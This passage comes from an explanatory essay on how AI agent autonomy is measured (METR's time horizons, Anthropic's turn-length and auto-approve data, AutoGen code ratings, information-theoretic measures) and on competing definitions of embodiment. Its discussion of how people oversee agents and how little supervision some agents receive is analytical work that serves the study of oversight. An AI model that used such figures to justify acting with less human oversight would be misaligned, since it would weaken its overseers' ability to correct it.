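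A model's chance of success can vary widely between tasks whose length matches its 50% horizon. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who found out which two-hour tasks the model reliably completes could use it for only those.

### Why the horizon is not a working time

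The five hours in a five-hour horizon are the time a person would take to do the task. METR says on its page that such a horizon does not mean an AI agent can work unsupervised for five hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, and one that works six times as fast would finish a five-hour task in 50 minutes. The estimate also assumes a person who is new to the work. An employee who already knew the code might need much less time.

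The time horizon also cannot show how much autonomy a model has in ordinary use, because METR gives every model the same amount. Nobody approves the model's actions or answers its questions during a run, so the user is always an observer in Feng and colleagues' terms. The time horizon is therefore best understood as a measure of how hard a task a model can complete without help.

A longer time horizon also does not proportionally reduce the supervision an AI needs. METR notes that an AI that needs half as many interventions may fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention takes longer. Some work is worth delegating only if the success rate is above 98%, particularly where mistakes are damaging and hard to spot.

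### How precise the horizon is

METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The interval was wide because the model could already do most of the tasks, leaving few long ones to show where it failed. By May 2026, METR was warning that its task set could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

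The times recorded for humans completing the tasks are another source of error. METR discards failed attempts, although a person giving up after six hours suggests that the task may well take longer. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that counting these failures raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people's times would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the growth rate is more reliable than any single model's horizon. However, ErnestScribbler could not test one possible bias in the growth rate. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, it would have underestimated how long those tasks take relative to the easy ones, and the doubling time would be wrong too.

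METR's formula assumes that every doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for an AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, dropped that assumption and estimated the relationship from the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks. Difficulty rose steadily with human time over most of the range but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. Nguyen and Fithian's curves predicted results on tasks not used in the fitting better than the version of METR's method they used for comparison, by all twelve of their criteria.

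This correction mostly affects models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes and barely changes the horizons of the strongest models. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each system's ability without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these estimates were almost identical to METR's horizons. METR's chart can therefore be a good record of models' ability at these tasks even in the range where its minutes are misleading. But difficulty may not keep rising steadily with human time when tasks take weeks, and Nguyen and Fithian expect that a standard fit would not reveal such a change.

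The same method gives very different horizons for different kinds of task, so a reported horizon is incomplete unless the kind of task is stated. METR found that horizons for mathematics were similar to those for software, but horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter, largely because the models perceived the screen poorly. It estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about 2 minutes.

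### The update of November 2026

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They had added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, along with more open-ended work. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon now doubles roughly every 3.6 months. METR had earlier estimated that, over the long run, it doubled every six or seven months. The newer rate amounts to about tenfold growth in a year, compared with three- or fourfold at the earlier one.

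The models did worse where success depends on judgment. In one exercise they designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But the researchers rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas models from a year earlier had been "clearly below" it. In another exercise the models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

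One likely reason for the gap is how companies train models. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, works best where a computer can check the result, as in coding and mathematics. The time horizon also relies on automatic scoring, so its tasks resemble those used in training. METR concedes in its note that anything a program can grade could also serve as training material, which makes it hard to build tasks that do not overstate the models' abilities. This is a serious limitation for an employer who wants to leave an agent unsupervised, because much unsupervised work involves deciding what is worth doing.

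Evidence from real work supports the same conclusion. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers the use of coding agents in the company's own research. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of training-run monitoring jobs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs a finished model. A model with a 40-hour horizon and the slope in the worked example should complete about 90% of three-hour tasks. The comparison is rough because the models and the slope may differ, but it is hard to attribute the whole gap to those differences.

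The writer Ramez Naam thinks the gap discredits the chart as a guide to real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that at an 80% success rate, the horizons implied by METR's method are 33 times those OpenAI observed internally and 41 times those Google observed. He estimated the METR-style horizons by converting from an index that combines many benchmarks. Naam also lists and answers the objection that the 80% threshold makes agents look especially bad at real work if employees sometimes assign tasks that nobody could complete. If a quarter of the assignments were impossible, no agent could reach 80% at any task length. Even so, the gap could still be large if the factor of 33 is well off, and METR has long warned that its tasks are cleaner than paid work. An agent's horizon on METR's tasks is therefore not a safe estimate of how long an assignment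 it can handle in an office.

### How long people leave agents to work

A company that runs an agent can observe how much autonomy people give it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with the company's models, including sessions of its coding agent, Claude Code. It measured the length of each turn, which is the time from an instruction until Claude finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

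The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and changed little over the period, but the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It rose smoothly, without jumping when new models came out. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* takes this as a sign that better models are not the whole explanation and that existing models could work with more autonomy than people give them. Users may have learned to trust the agent, or brought it longer jobs. A few heavy users changing their habits could also raise a figure based on so small a share of turns, so it is a poor guide to typical use.

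Experienced users of Claude Code supervised it differently from new users. By default, it asks for approval before many of its actions, but users can choose to approve everything automatically. New users did this in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions of experience did it in over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

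*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* attributes both trends to a change of strategy. Beginners tend to check each action before it happens, so they have less need to stop the agent halfway. Experienced users let it run and step in when something goes wrong. On the OECD's scale, they have moved from a system that acts only if a person approves to one that acts unless a person steps in. If a turn contains ten actions, a user who approves each one intervenes ten times per turn, whereas a user who approves everything in advance and interrupts 9% of turns intervenes about once in eleven turns. Anyone who counted only interruptions would conclude that experienced users give the agent less autonomy, when they give it far more.

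Some of the difference may exist because people who found the agent unreliable stopped using it before they reached 750 sessions. That would leave a more trusting group even if nobody had come to trust the agent more.

These figures measure autonomy in the engineering sense more directly than the time horizon does, since they record when people intervened. The two can also differ widely. When METR put the horizon of Opus 4.5 at nearly five hours, even the 99.9th percentile turn lasted only about 45 minutes. Anthropic cautions against comparing them directly, because METR's figure is the time a person would need for a task, in a test without human interaction or real consequences. Turn length is the time the machine spends, and it depends on what people ask for, so even a very capable agent will have short turns if it receives only small requests.

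Turn length and horizon can move in opposite directions. If a new model does the same work twice as fast, its turns will be half as long while its horizon stays the same or grows. An agent that keeps retrying the same failed repair could have a very long turn and accomplish nothing. Turn length is evidence of how long people tolerate leaving an agent alone, but it is weak evidence of whether they were right to do so.

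### Reading the code

In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) propose to assess an agent's "decision autonomy", its ability to carry out decisions without human oversight, by inspecting its orchestration code instead of running it. This code is the part of the harness that passes information between the model, its tools and the user. The method avoids the danger of letting an unfamiliar agent act, costs little, and could be applied to thousands of agents.

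One method of measuring autonomy was developed for AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents. Three researchers scored ten AutoGen applications from low to high autonomy on five attributes. Two of these, actions and environment, determine how much impact an agent can have, and the other three concern oversight.

| Attribute | Lowest autonomy | Highest autonomy | Applications rated low / middle / high |
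|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Can run any code | 0 / 2 / 8 |
| Environment | Limited internet access, memory and computing | Open access to the internet and the local machine | 1 / 2 / 7 |
| Orchestration | Fixed sequence of steps | No set end to the interaction | 2 / 5 / 3 |
| Human in the loop | Always consults the user | Never consults the user | 2 / 1 / 7 |
| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | No logs | 5 / 5 / 0 |

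Some of these attributes are easy to find in the code. AutoGen, for example, has a human-input setting with three values. On "always", an agent asks for input after every step; on "terminate", it continues until the user tells it to stop; and on "never", it does not wait for human input. Inspectors can also see whether the agent runs in a container, a closed-off space from which it cannot directly alter the host computer.

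A single application's ratings can be uneven. GPT-Academic always consults its user, which is the lowest autonomy rating for human involvement, but it can run any code on an unprotected machine and has no set end to its interactions. Cihon and colleagues do not combine the five ratings into one score, so they avoid having to choose weights, which is a problem for indices of general intelligence.

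The raters agreed fairly well overall, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.64, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For actions, kappa was only 0.30. A developer can add custom tools or a different framework, and an inspector may not recognise everything these allow an agent to do. The low agreement on actions is a concern because a mistake about what an agent can do matters more for safety than a mistake about its logs.

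The setting for human input can also mislead, because an application may have one agent that talks to the user and several others that work without consulting anyone. Cihon and colleagues also ask whether an agent that needs approval only after trying several search tools is more autonomous than one that needs it after every mouse click. It is more autonomous in the engineering sense, because it does more between interventions, but a three-level rating may not separate the two.

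Two of the five attributes, actions and environment, belong to what Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call efficacy. Observability is also a doubtful sign of autonomy, since keeping a log that nobody reads does not make an agent less independent. The method works better as an inventory of risk factors than as a measure of one property. It also leaves out the model, so the same code would receive the same ratings whether its model can work for a week or loses track of its task after five minutes. This is its sharpest difference from the time horizon.

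### Information from a system's own past

Decision autonomy is a form of what Cihon and colleagues call behavioural autonomy, which they contrast with constitutive autonomy, or how a system makes and sustains itself. A thermostat can run for a year without human intervention, but the temperature of the room determines everything it does. Researchers in artificial life have tried to measure autonomy in ways that account for the environment's influence.

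Bertschinger, Olbrich and colleagues (2008), in *Autonomy*, started from two intuitions: the surroundings should not determine what an autonomous system does, and the system's own state should. Their basic measure, which they called tentative, can be written as

A = H(next state | surroundings) − H(next state | surroundings and own past).

H is entropy, the uncertainty in bits that remains given what follows the vertical bar. The measure is how much knowing the system's past improves a prediction made from the history of its surroundings. It is zero for a remote-controlled car, because the controller's signals determine what the car does. It is also zero for pure noise, because nothing predicts it, so unpredictability alone does not count as autonomy.

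Seth's *Measuring Autonomy and Emergence via Granger Causality* (2010) offered a version that is easier to calculate from data. An investigator predicts a variable from the past of its surroundings, then again with the variable's own past included. The measure is the natural logarithm of the first prediction's error variance divided by the second's. If including the variable's own past cuts the error variance from 4 to 1, the result is ln(4), or about 1.39. In Seth's simulations of predators and prey, evolution made the agents more autonomous by this measure.

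A free-running clock is a hard case for both. If the clock shows only the hour and the room gives no hint of the time, someone who sees only the room faces twelve equally likely possibilities, an uncertainty of log₂(12) = 3.58 bits. Someone who also saw the clock an hour ago has no uncertainty. The table compares the clock with three other twelve-state systems.

| System | Uncertainty given the surroundings | Uncertainty given its own past as well | A |
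|---|---|---|---|
| Clock alone in the room | 3.58 bits | 0 | 3.58 bits |
| Twelve-sided die, rolled every hour | 3.58 bits | 3.58 bits | 0 |
| Dial that somebody sets by remote control | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clock beside another that shows the same time | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The clock alone gets the highest result possible for a system with twelve states. With Seth's measure, the result has no upper limit, because a perfectly regular clock's past predicts its behaviour without error, which makes the ratio's denominator zero. Yet the clock has no goals, makes no decisions and cannot repair itself. It scores well because nothing around it affects it. A pedestrian who stops whenever a car comes scores lower, because the traffic partly predicts what the pedestrian does.

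The last row shows a separate problem. Adding a second clock lowers the first clock's measured autonomy from the maximum to zero, even though the second does not affect the first. An observer can read the time from the second clock, so the first clock's own past adds no information. Bertschinger and colleagues recognised that correlations alone cannot show whether a system or its surroundings is responsible for what happens. They proposed a causal version of the measure for cases in which the investigator knows what influences what. This version would return the first clock to the maximum of 3.58 bits, because moving the second clock's hands does not affect it.

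The measures therefore capture self-determination only in the narrow sense of independence from outside causes. A system that governs or maintains itself may need this independence, but the clock example shows that independence alone is not enough.

### Four measurements of one agent

Suppose a company maintains its software with an agent built on the model with a 50% horizon of 5 hours. The agent writes and runs its own code in a container. Most of the user's requests are small, and the agent asks after each piece of work whether to continue. The table shows the result each kind of measure would probably give, then the effect of two changes to the agent.

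| Measure | The agent as described | Without the question after each piece of work | With a weaker model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | 5 hours at 50%, about 1 hour at 80% | No change | Shorter |
| Observed use | Median turn under a minute | Longer turns | Longer or shorter turns |
| Code inspection | High for actions, middle for environment and human involvement | High for human involvement | No change |
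| Information from its own past | Low for small requests, higher during long jobs | Probably higher | Unclear |

If the agent no longer asks a person the question, it has more autonomy in the engineering sense, but its time horizon stays the same because METR's tests never include anyone to answer. Replacing the model doesn't change the permissions in the code, but the agent may no longer be fit to use them. Its turns might get shorter because it stops early, or longer because it has trouble with work the old model did easily.

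The information measure is the hardest to apply. An investigator would have to reduce the agent's enormous number of possible states to a few, such as reading, writing, testing and waiting. The result would depend on that choice and on where the investigator draws the boundary between the agent and its environment. If the agent's notes and the code it has written count as part of the agent, its own past explains much of what it does during a long job. If they count as part of the environment, the same behaviour becomes a response to the environment, and the agent looks much less autonomous.

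## What embodiment means and how it can be measured

The boundary between an agent and its environment matters even more for embodiment, because people usually draw it around a body. Yet many researchers who use the word "embodiment" do not require a body, and Riegler (2002), in *When is a cognitive system embodied?*, complained that nobody seemed able to define it without including trivial cases. For engineers, embodied AI means robots. Ziemke observes in *Embodied AI as Science* that scientists who model natural minds use the term less consistently, to mean either that the model has a body or that the intelligence it models depends on one. For example, a computer simulation of a baby learning to crawl has no physical body, but it models a kind of learning that needs one.

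### From coupling to a living body

In *What's that Thing Called Embodiment?*, Ziemke (2003) sorted the notions of embodiment he found in the literature into six groups. Four of them, roughly from weakest to strongest, are structural coupling, physical presence, an organism-like body and a living body.

Two things are structurally coupled if each can change the state of the other. *On Bots and Bacteria* (Quick, Dautenhahn and colleagues, 1999) uses this idea to define embodiment. A system is embodied in an environment if, whenever both exist, some possible states of each can disturb the other. Quick and colleagues wanted roboticists and software researchers to be able to use the same definition, so physical matter counts only through its effect on the relationship between the system and its environment.

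The definition is exact, but a granite outcrop in Antarctica satisfies it, because the wind disturbs the rock and the rock disturbs the flow of air. Ziemke takes this example from Quick and colleagues' work and notes that few cognitive scientists would call it embodied cognition. Riegler objected that every system is coupled to its environment in some sense, so the definition excludes nothing. He proposed that a system is embodied if it has become competent in the environment in which it developed. That excludes the rock but would include a computer program that had organised itself instead of following an explicit design. Ziemke calls this historical embodiment. It doesn't fit neatly into the order from weak to strong, because it would include a program with no physical body but exclude a newly built robot.

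Requiring physical presence excludes software but still includes rocks, tables and chairs. The roboticist Rodney Brooks required a connection to the world through sensors and motors, which seems closer to what people mean by embodiment. Ziemke decided against making this a separate notion because it is hard to distinguish a sensor from any other channel of influence. For example, one would have to explain why a wooden door that swells in damp weather is not sensing the moisture.

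A more demanding notion requires a body with a form or senses like those of an organism. The resemblance can be slight. One small wheeled robot, built to model how crickets find each other by sound, resembled a cricket only in having two microphones as far apart as a cricket's ears. This spacing reduced the processing the robot needed to respond to the right frequencies. Humanoid robots are the most ambitious example. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that a neural network with no sense of up and down or front and back was very unlikely to generalise as people do. Ziemke replies that hands and legs may well be essential to humanlike thought, but this notion of embodiment does not explain why.

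The strongest of the four notions requires a living body, which maintains itself as a bacterium does when it rebuilds its membrane. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela called such systems autopoietic, or self-producing. By contrast, people make a robot's parts and replace them when they break. Ziemke thought only organisms had this kind of embodiment so far, although he thought self-repairing materials might change that. He also objected that tying cognition so closely to life leaves out what makes human thought particularly interesting, since a bacterium qualifies as well as a person.

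### Embodiment as a matter of degree

A system can meet Quick and colleagues' definition without interacting with its environment in an interesting way, and the channels between the two can differ enormously. They therefore suggested measuring embodiment by the complexity of the whole relationship, which would reflect the bandwidth of the channels and the amount of computation in the interaction. By this measure, the rock would still be embodied, but presumably only slightly.

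Bandwidth is the easiest of these to calculate. Suppose a robot's camera sends 30 images a second, each with 640 by 480 pixels and 8 bits per pixel. The robot receives about 74 million bits a second. If it sends a 10-bit command to each of 20 joints 100 times a second, its output is 20,000 bits a second. A thermostat that reads one of 64 temperatures every minute and switches a heater on or off receives 6 bits a minute and sends 1. By this measure, the robot is far more embodied than the thermostat, which seems right. But a software agent on a server with a gigabit connection can exchange up to a billion bits a second with the internet, which would make it more embodied than the robot.

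The rock is a problem here too, because the measure depends on an implicit choice of how finely to describe the system. The wind changes the rock's shape extremely slowly, but if the rock's state includes the vibration of every crystal, the wind affects it through a vast number of channels at once, and the rock may outscore the robot.

Narrow channels can also support impressive behaviour. The bacterium *E. coli* has receptors that cannot detect where a nutrient is coming from, and it can do little except swim smoothly or tumble in a random direction. But it tumbles less when it meets more food, which is enough for it to follow nutrients across concentrations that differ by a factor of about 100,000. Inspired by the bacterium, Quick and colleagues were writing Phenomorph, a program that would relate to web pages in the same way, with keywords as the nutrients and hyperlinks as the means of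 movement. Phenomorph responded to its surroundings in varied ways but could not yet home in on information as the bacterium does on food. A measure based on bandwidth alone could miss that difference in ability.

*The Peculiarities of Robot Embodiment (EmCorp-Scale)* (Hoffmann, Bock and Rosenthal v. d. Pütten, 2018) also treats embodiment as a matter of degree, but measures it with a questionnaire about how people perceive an artificial agent's bodily abilities. The questionnaire is useful for studying how people react to robots. However, it measures impressions, so a lifelike cartoon character could score higher than an industrial arm.

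### Modelling one's own effects

In 2023 Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues proposed a criterion for embodiment based on what a system computes. Embodiment was one of 14 signs they listed that an AI system might be conscious, according to *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026). A system meets the criterion if it has a model of how its outputs affect its inputs, including some systematic effects, and uses the model in perception or control. Such a model helps a system distinguish changes it caused from changes in the world. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a physical body is not the key feature.

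When people turn their heads to the left, everything in front of them shifts to the right in their field of view. The brain can predict this shift from the command to the neck muscles, so the room does not seem to move. If something in view moves in a way the brain did not predict, it is probably moving itself. Similar predictions help people control their movements. Someone reaching for a cup can compare where the hand should be by now with where it seems to be, and correct the movement before it ends.

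Modeling the consequences of its actions is not enough to make a system embodied if it uses the model only to plan. AlphaGo predicted how a game might continue after each possible move, but Butlin and colleagues did not count it as embodied. It had no position in space from which it perceived the board, and its opponent's replies could affect every new input it received.

Under this criterion, a system with a simulated body can be a better candidate for embodiment than one with a real body. Butlin and colleagues considered PaLM-E, a language model that plans a robot's actions while a separate program moves the robot. The language model was trained to predict text, and the movement program was trained to imitate people controlling a robot. Neither learned from the effects of its own actions, so it was hard to see how the combined system could have acquired the model that the criterion requires.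 A simulated rat with 38 degrees of freedom was a better candidate because it learned by trial and error. But nothing in its surroundings changed by itself, and it could perhaps solve its tasks with a stock of standard movements. Butlin and colleagues thought AdA, a DeepMind agent that controlled a simple figure in a virtual world, was the most likely of the three to qualify. Its training required it to make predictions from sequences of its own past inputs and actions.

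These verdicts rest on how each system was trained and what its design would allow, since nobody had looked for the model directly. A tester could get better evidence by shifting a robot's camera by the same amount as one of the robot's own movements does, and checking whether the robot treats the two shifts differently.

The criterion does not require a system's outputs to affect its inputs. Butlin and colleagues worked from computational functionalism, the view that performing the right computations is enough for consciousness. Under that view, two systems that perform identical computations must get the same verdict, even if one acts on the world and the other receives inputs that match its outputs by coincidence. The criterion is therefore almost the reverse of structural coupling, which requires a system and its environment to affect each other but does not require the system to model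 that influence. A later version of the method, *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems*, leaves room for other theories of consciousness. *From cacophony to hierarchy* adds indicators from theories that require an organism or its interaction with an environment.

### What the body contributes

Some bodies do work that a controller would otherwise have to do. In 1990 Tad McGeer described a two-legged machine that walks down a gentle slope without motors, sensors or electronics. Its natural-looking gait comes from gravity, the slope, and the weight and proportions of its legs, and breaks down if these change. Zahedi and Ay (2013), in *Quantifying Morphological Computation*, use this passive dynamic walker to introduce morphological computation, the contribution that a body and its environment make to behaviour without the controller. For example, the shape of an insect's wings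 in flight depends on their veins, their flexibility and the air, as well as on the insect's muscles. Zahedi and Ay accept that a purely mechanical walker does not compute anything in the ordinary sense, but they use it because it reproduces what human legs contribute to human walking.

They measure this contribution by comparing predictions. The "world" in their formulas is the body together with the surroundings it interacts with, and the "action" is the signal that the controller sends to the motors. In the notation used earlier for autonomy, their two measures are

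action measure = 1 − [H(next state | current state) − H(next state | current state, action)] ÷ log₂ N,

world measure = [H(next state | action) − H(next state | current state, action)] ÷ log₂ N.

N is the number of possible world states, and H is the remaining uncertainty in bits. The action measure is 1 minus the amount the controller's signal adds to a prediction made from the current state. The world measure is the amount the current state adds to a prediction made from the signal. On both measures, 0 means no morphological computation and 1 means the maximum.

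The table applies the measures to four imaginary machines. Each has four equally common postures, so log₂ N is 2 bits.

| Machine | Action measure | World measure |
|---|---|---|
| Passive walker that goes through the postures in order | 1 − 0/2 = 1 | 2/2 = 1 |
| Puppet whose controller picks each new posture at random | 1 − 2/2 = 0 | 0/2 = 0 |
| Robot that tumbles at random, whatever its motors do | 1 − 0/2 = 1 | 0/2 = 0 |
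| Robot whose controller responds to each posture with its own fixed command, which sets the next posture | 1 − 0/2 = 1 | 0/2 = 0 |

The measures agree about the walker and the puppet but give opposite results for both robots. The tumbling robot gets 1 on the action measure because its controller has no influence, and 0 on the world measure because its current posture has no influence either. In the last row, the controller alone determines how the robot moves, but the action measure still gives the maximum because anyone who knows the robot's posture can already predict the command and its result. When two things always go together, like the two clocks that show the same time, we cannot tell from correlations which one is responsible.

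An investigator can rarely record the full state of a body and its surroundings, so Zahedi and Ay adapted their measures to use the system's sensor readings instead. The result then depends partly on which sensors the system has.

Neither measure is a general scale of embodiment, and Zahedi and Ay do not offer either as one. The measures show how the work is divided, not how complex or good the behaviour is. A boulder rolling downhill would score the maximum on the action measure, and a precise industrial arm would score much lower because its controller determines so much of what it does. Zahedi and Ay point out that morphological computation conflicts with empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's actions can influence what happens next. They speculate that a well-designed machine would balance the two. BigDog, a four-legged robot, may be an example, because its hydraulic legs and general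 build help its controller keep it balanced on slippery ground.

### Grounding

People often bring up embodiment when they are asking about meaning. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described the symbol grounding problem, which is how symbols can mean anything to a system that connects them only to other symbols. Someone who knew no Chinese and had only a Chinese dictionary written in Chinese could look up every word and find only more Chinese words. Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, frames the question for a language model as whether its internal tokens are connected to anything besides other tokens.

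Having a body is one way to connect words to things outside language. A robot that has picked up and dropped cups, for example, can tie the word "cup" to that experience. But Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, argue that a digital environment can also provide this connection. They define grounding as the assignment of consistent, causal values to symbols, based on things outside the symbols, and embodiment as spatial presence in the physical world. They imagine an agent on a server that browses the internet, keeps files as a memory and writes its own tools. When this agent uses a file's name, the name refers to something it can open, change or find missing, so the agent can discover that it was wrong about the file even though it has no body.

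Ma and Narayanan argue that running on a physical server does not give an agent a body, because a computer's physical form does not influence its computations. This is a good reason, but it also applies to the computer inside a robot. The relevant difference must therefore be the robot's limbs and sensors, so spatial presence alone is too broad a definition of embodiment.

Ma and Narayanan also hold that embodiment entails grounding, which seems too strong. A robot could roll around a room while playing recorded sentences at random. It would be physically present, but its words would have no connection to the room. The AI researcher Joanna Bryson made a related point in *Embodiment vs Memetics*, written before large language models. She accepted that robots had acquired small vocabularies through their bodies, but she knew of no clear case in which embodiment had improved a natural language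 processing system. She concluded that embodiment was not a sufficient explanation of meaning.

### Having a body and maintaining one

Beaulieu and Kriegman (2023), in *Glamour muscles*, argue that having a body and moving it around does not make a machine embodied. They think a program without a body could learn from a large enough dataset whatever a robot learns about cause and effect by acting and so choosing its own inputs. This ability to choose inputs, the usual argument for robots, therefore makes learning more efficient but not different in kind. They also see nothing special about movement in space, and argue that a language model that helped to shape how people use language would have a linguistic counterpart to a body.

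Beaulieu and Kriegman argue that current robots play no part in making or maintaining themselves. Engineers decide in advance what will count as an input or an output, and the machine cannot change that decision. Even a program that rewrites itself can alter only what its designers allowed it to alter. An image classifier, for example, would not develop sensitivity to temperature even if that would help it. Living things have acquired new senses because changes that helped them survive could become part of how they work. Beaulieu and Kriegman call today's robots "glamour muscles" because they copy the look of life without this underlying capacity.

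A system counts as embodied only if its survival matters to how it works. A phone that warns its owner of a low battery doesn't qualify, because running out of power has no lasting effect on it and it works just as well once recharged. A soufflé is fragile, but it doesn't qualify either, because it does nothing to prevent its collapse. Beaulieu and Kriegman conclude that a program unable to move through physical space could, under the right conditions, be more embodied than a walking, talking robot.

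Their criterion resembles the biological notion of a living body, but it drops the requirement of physical presence, so it cannot simply go at the top of Ziemke's order. It also combines self-maintenance, such as the healing and regulation a person's body does every day, with the acquisition of new senses, which evolve over many generations. If the criterion requires an individual to be able to acquire new senses, most people would have trouble meeting it. Self-maintenance alone is a clearer requirement and easier to check, because a tester can damage a system or cut off its energy and observe how it responds.

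Mossbridge (2024), in *Making High-Level AI Design Decisions Explicit Using a "Binary Stream" System-Designation Approach*, counts an AI system as embodied if it has continuous access to information about its own hardware and software, such as its battery level. An AI that monitored the battery of the phone in Beaulieu and Kriegman's example would meet this definition but not theirs.

### Five cases

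The table applies each criterion to the same five cases. It includes grounding for comparison, although grounding is not a form of embodiment. The chatbot only exchanges text with its user. The simulated creature is like the virtual rat. The robot does only what a remote operator tells it to.

| Criterion | Chatbot | Agent with tools on a server | Simulated creature | Remote-controlled robot | Paralysed person |
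|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural coupling | Yes, through text | Yes, through files and networks | Yes, with its virtual world | Yes | Yes |
| Physical presence | Only its server | Only its server | Only its computer | Yes | Yes |
| Organism-like body | No | No | Only in simulation | Depends on its shape | Yes |
| Living body | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Models its own effects and uses the model in perception or control | Doubtful | Possible | Plausible | Not without its operator | Yes, if the model survives the loss of movement |
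| Morphological computation | No body to measure | No body to measure | Yes, from its simulated limbs | Yes, more with springy legs than with rigid ones | Hard to interpret |
| Maintains itself | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Grounded symbols | Disputed | Yes, for its files and tools | Only if it uses symbols | Only through its operator | Yes |

The chatbot and the server agent differ most in whether they model their own effects. A chatbot's outputs affect its inputs, since its earlier replies become part of its later input, but it has little need to work out which changes it caused. An agent that shares a folder with other people needs to tell its own edits from theirs when a file has changed. That is arguably the same skill as telling whether one's head has turned or the room has moved, though the agent has no position in space. An agent that uses its predictions only to plan its next command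 would fail for the same reason as AlphaGo.

The robot's results depend on whether the system includes its operator. Without the operator, the robot has a physical body but no model of anything. With the operator, the system has both, but most of the model is in a person who may be in another country. Aymerich-Franch, in *Is mediated embodiment the response to embodied cognition?*, uses the term "mediated embodiment" for the way people can come to inhabit a humanoid robot or a virtual figure. In this sense, the person is embodied and the robot is the body. Researchers who study artificial limbs have made a similar experience measurable. *Prosthetic embodiment* recommends treating it as a combination of ownership, the feeling that the limb is part of one's own body, and agency, the feeling of controlling it. A robot's operator could report both, but their answers would not show whether the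 robot is embodied when nobody is controlling it.

A definition of embodiment should not exclude paralysed people. A strict requirement for working motors would exclude them, and Mossbridge cites this case as a reason to accept sensing without movement. The output-input criterion is less likely to exclude them, because many paralysed people can still move their eyes, and those who cannot may still perceive the world with a model they learned earlier. The action measure of morphological computation gives the strangest result. If the brain's commands no longer move the limbs, they add nothing to a prediction of where the limbs will be, so the measure gives its maximum of 1. The passive walker gets the same score, even though its body produces movement and the paralysed limbs do not.

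## Whether general intelligence requires a body

People who say that general intelligence requires a body may mean one of three things. The developmental claim is that a system can become intelligent only by learning through a body. The constitutive claim is that having a body is part of what it is to be intelligent. The scope claim is that AGI must be able to do physical work, such as cooking or plumbing, because people can.

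Suppose engineers trained an AI in a robot for ten years, then copied it onto a server and dismantled the robot. Under the developmental claim, the copy can still be intelligent because it learned through a body. Under the constitutive claim, it lost at least part of its intelligence when it lost its body. Under the scope claim, it is no longer AGI because it can't do physical tasks such as cooking, even if it reasons as well as before.

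*Embodied Intelligence* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defends a version of the developmental claim. It draws on the psychologist Linda Smith's embodiment hypothesis, which holds that human cognition emerges from interaction with the physical world, as when infants learn how objects behave by handling them. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (Pothos and Widdows, 2025) comes closer to the constitutive claim. It lists embodiment, invention, complex inference and self-awareness among the things besides language that the greatest human achievements require. *Large language models for artificial general intelligence (AGI)* (Mumuni and Mumuni, 2025) expects AGI to solve problems that require sensorimotor control, the use of the senses to guide movement. That is a scope claim, but the paper also treats embodiment as a foundation that language models need to reach human-level intelligence.

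### The argument from evolution

In 1991 Rodney Brooks argued that AI research should be based on mobile robots. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Evolution took far longer to produce perception and movement than to add language and abstract reasoning.
2. The abilities that took longest are the hardest to produce, and the later ones depend on them.
3. Researchers should therefore build machines that can cope with the physical world, after which the higher abilities will be comparatively easy.

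Zador, Escola and colleagues (2022) argue in *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* that most of the work of building general AI lies in matching the perception and movement of animals. They infer this from the roboticist Hans Moravec's view that abstract thought is "a new trick, perhaps less than 100 thousand years old", which works only because much older sensorimotor knowledge supports it.

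The premise about time is sound, and events have supported the idea that movement is hard. GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics in *A Definition of AGI*, while robots still have trouble with kitchen tasks. But the same contrast counts against the idea that reasoning must come after movement. Evolution had to produce abilities in an order that kept each organism alive, and mathematical ability is of little use to an animal that can't find food, but engineers don't have to follow that order.

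Defenders of the developmental claim can reply that people with bodies wrote the text from which language models learn. This is a fair point, but it weakens the claim considerably, because it now requires only that somebody had a body, not that the machine did.

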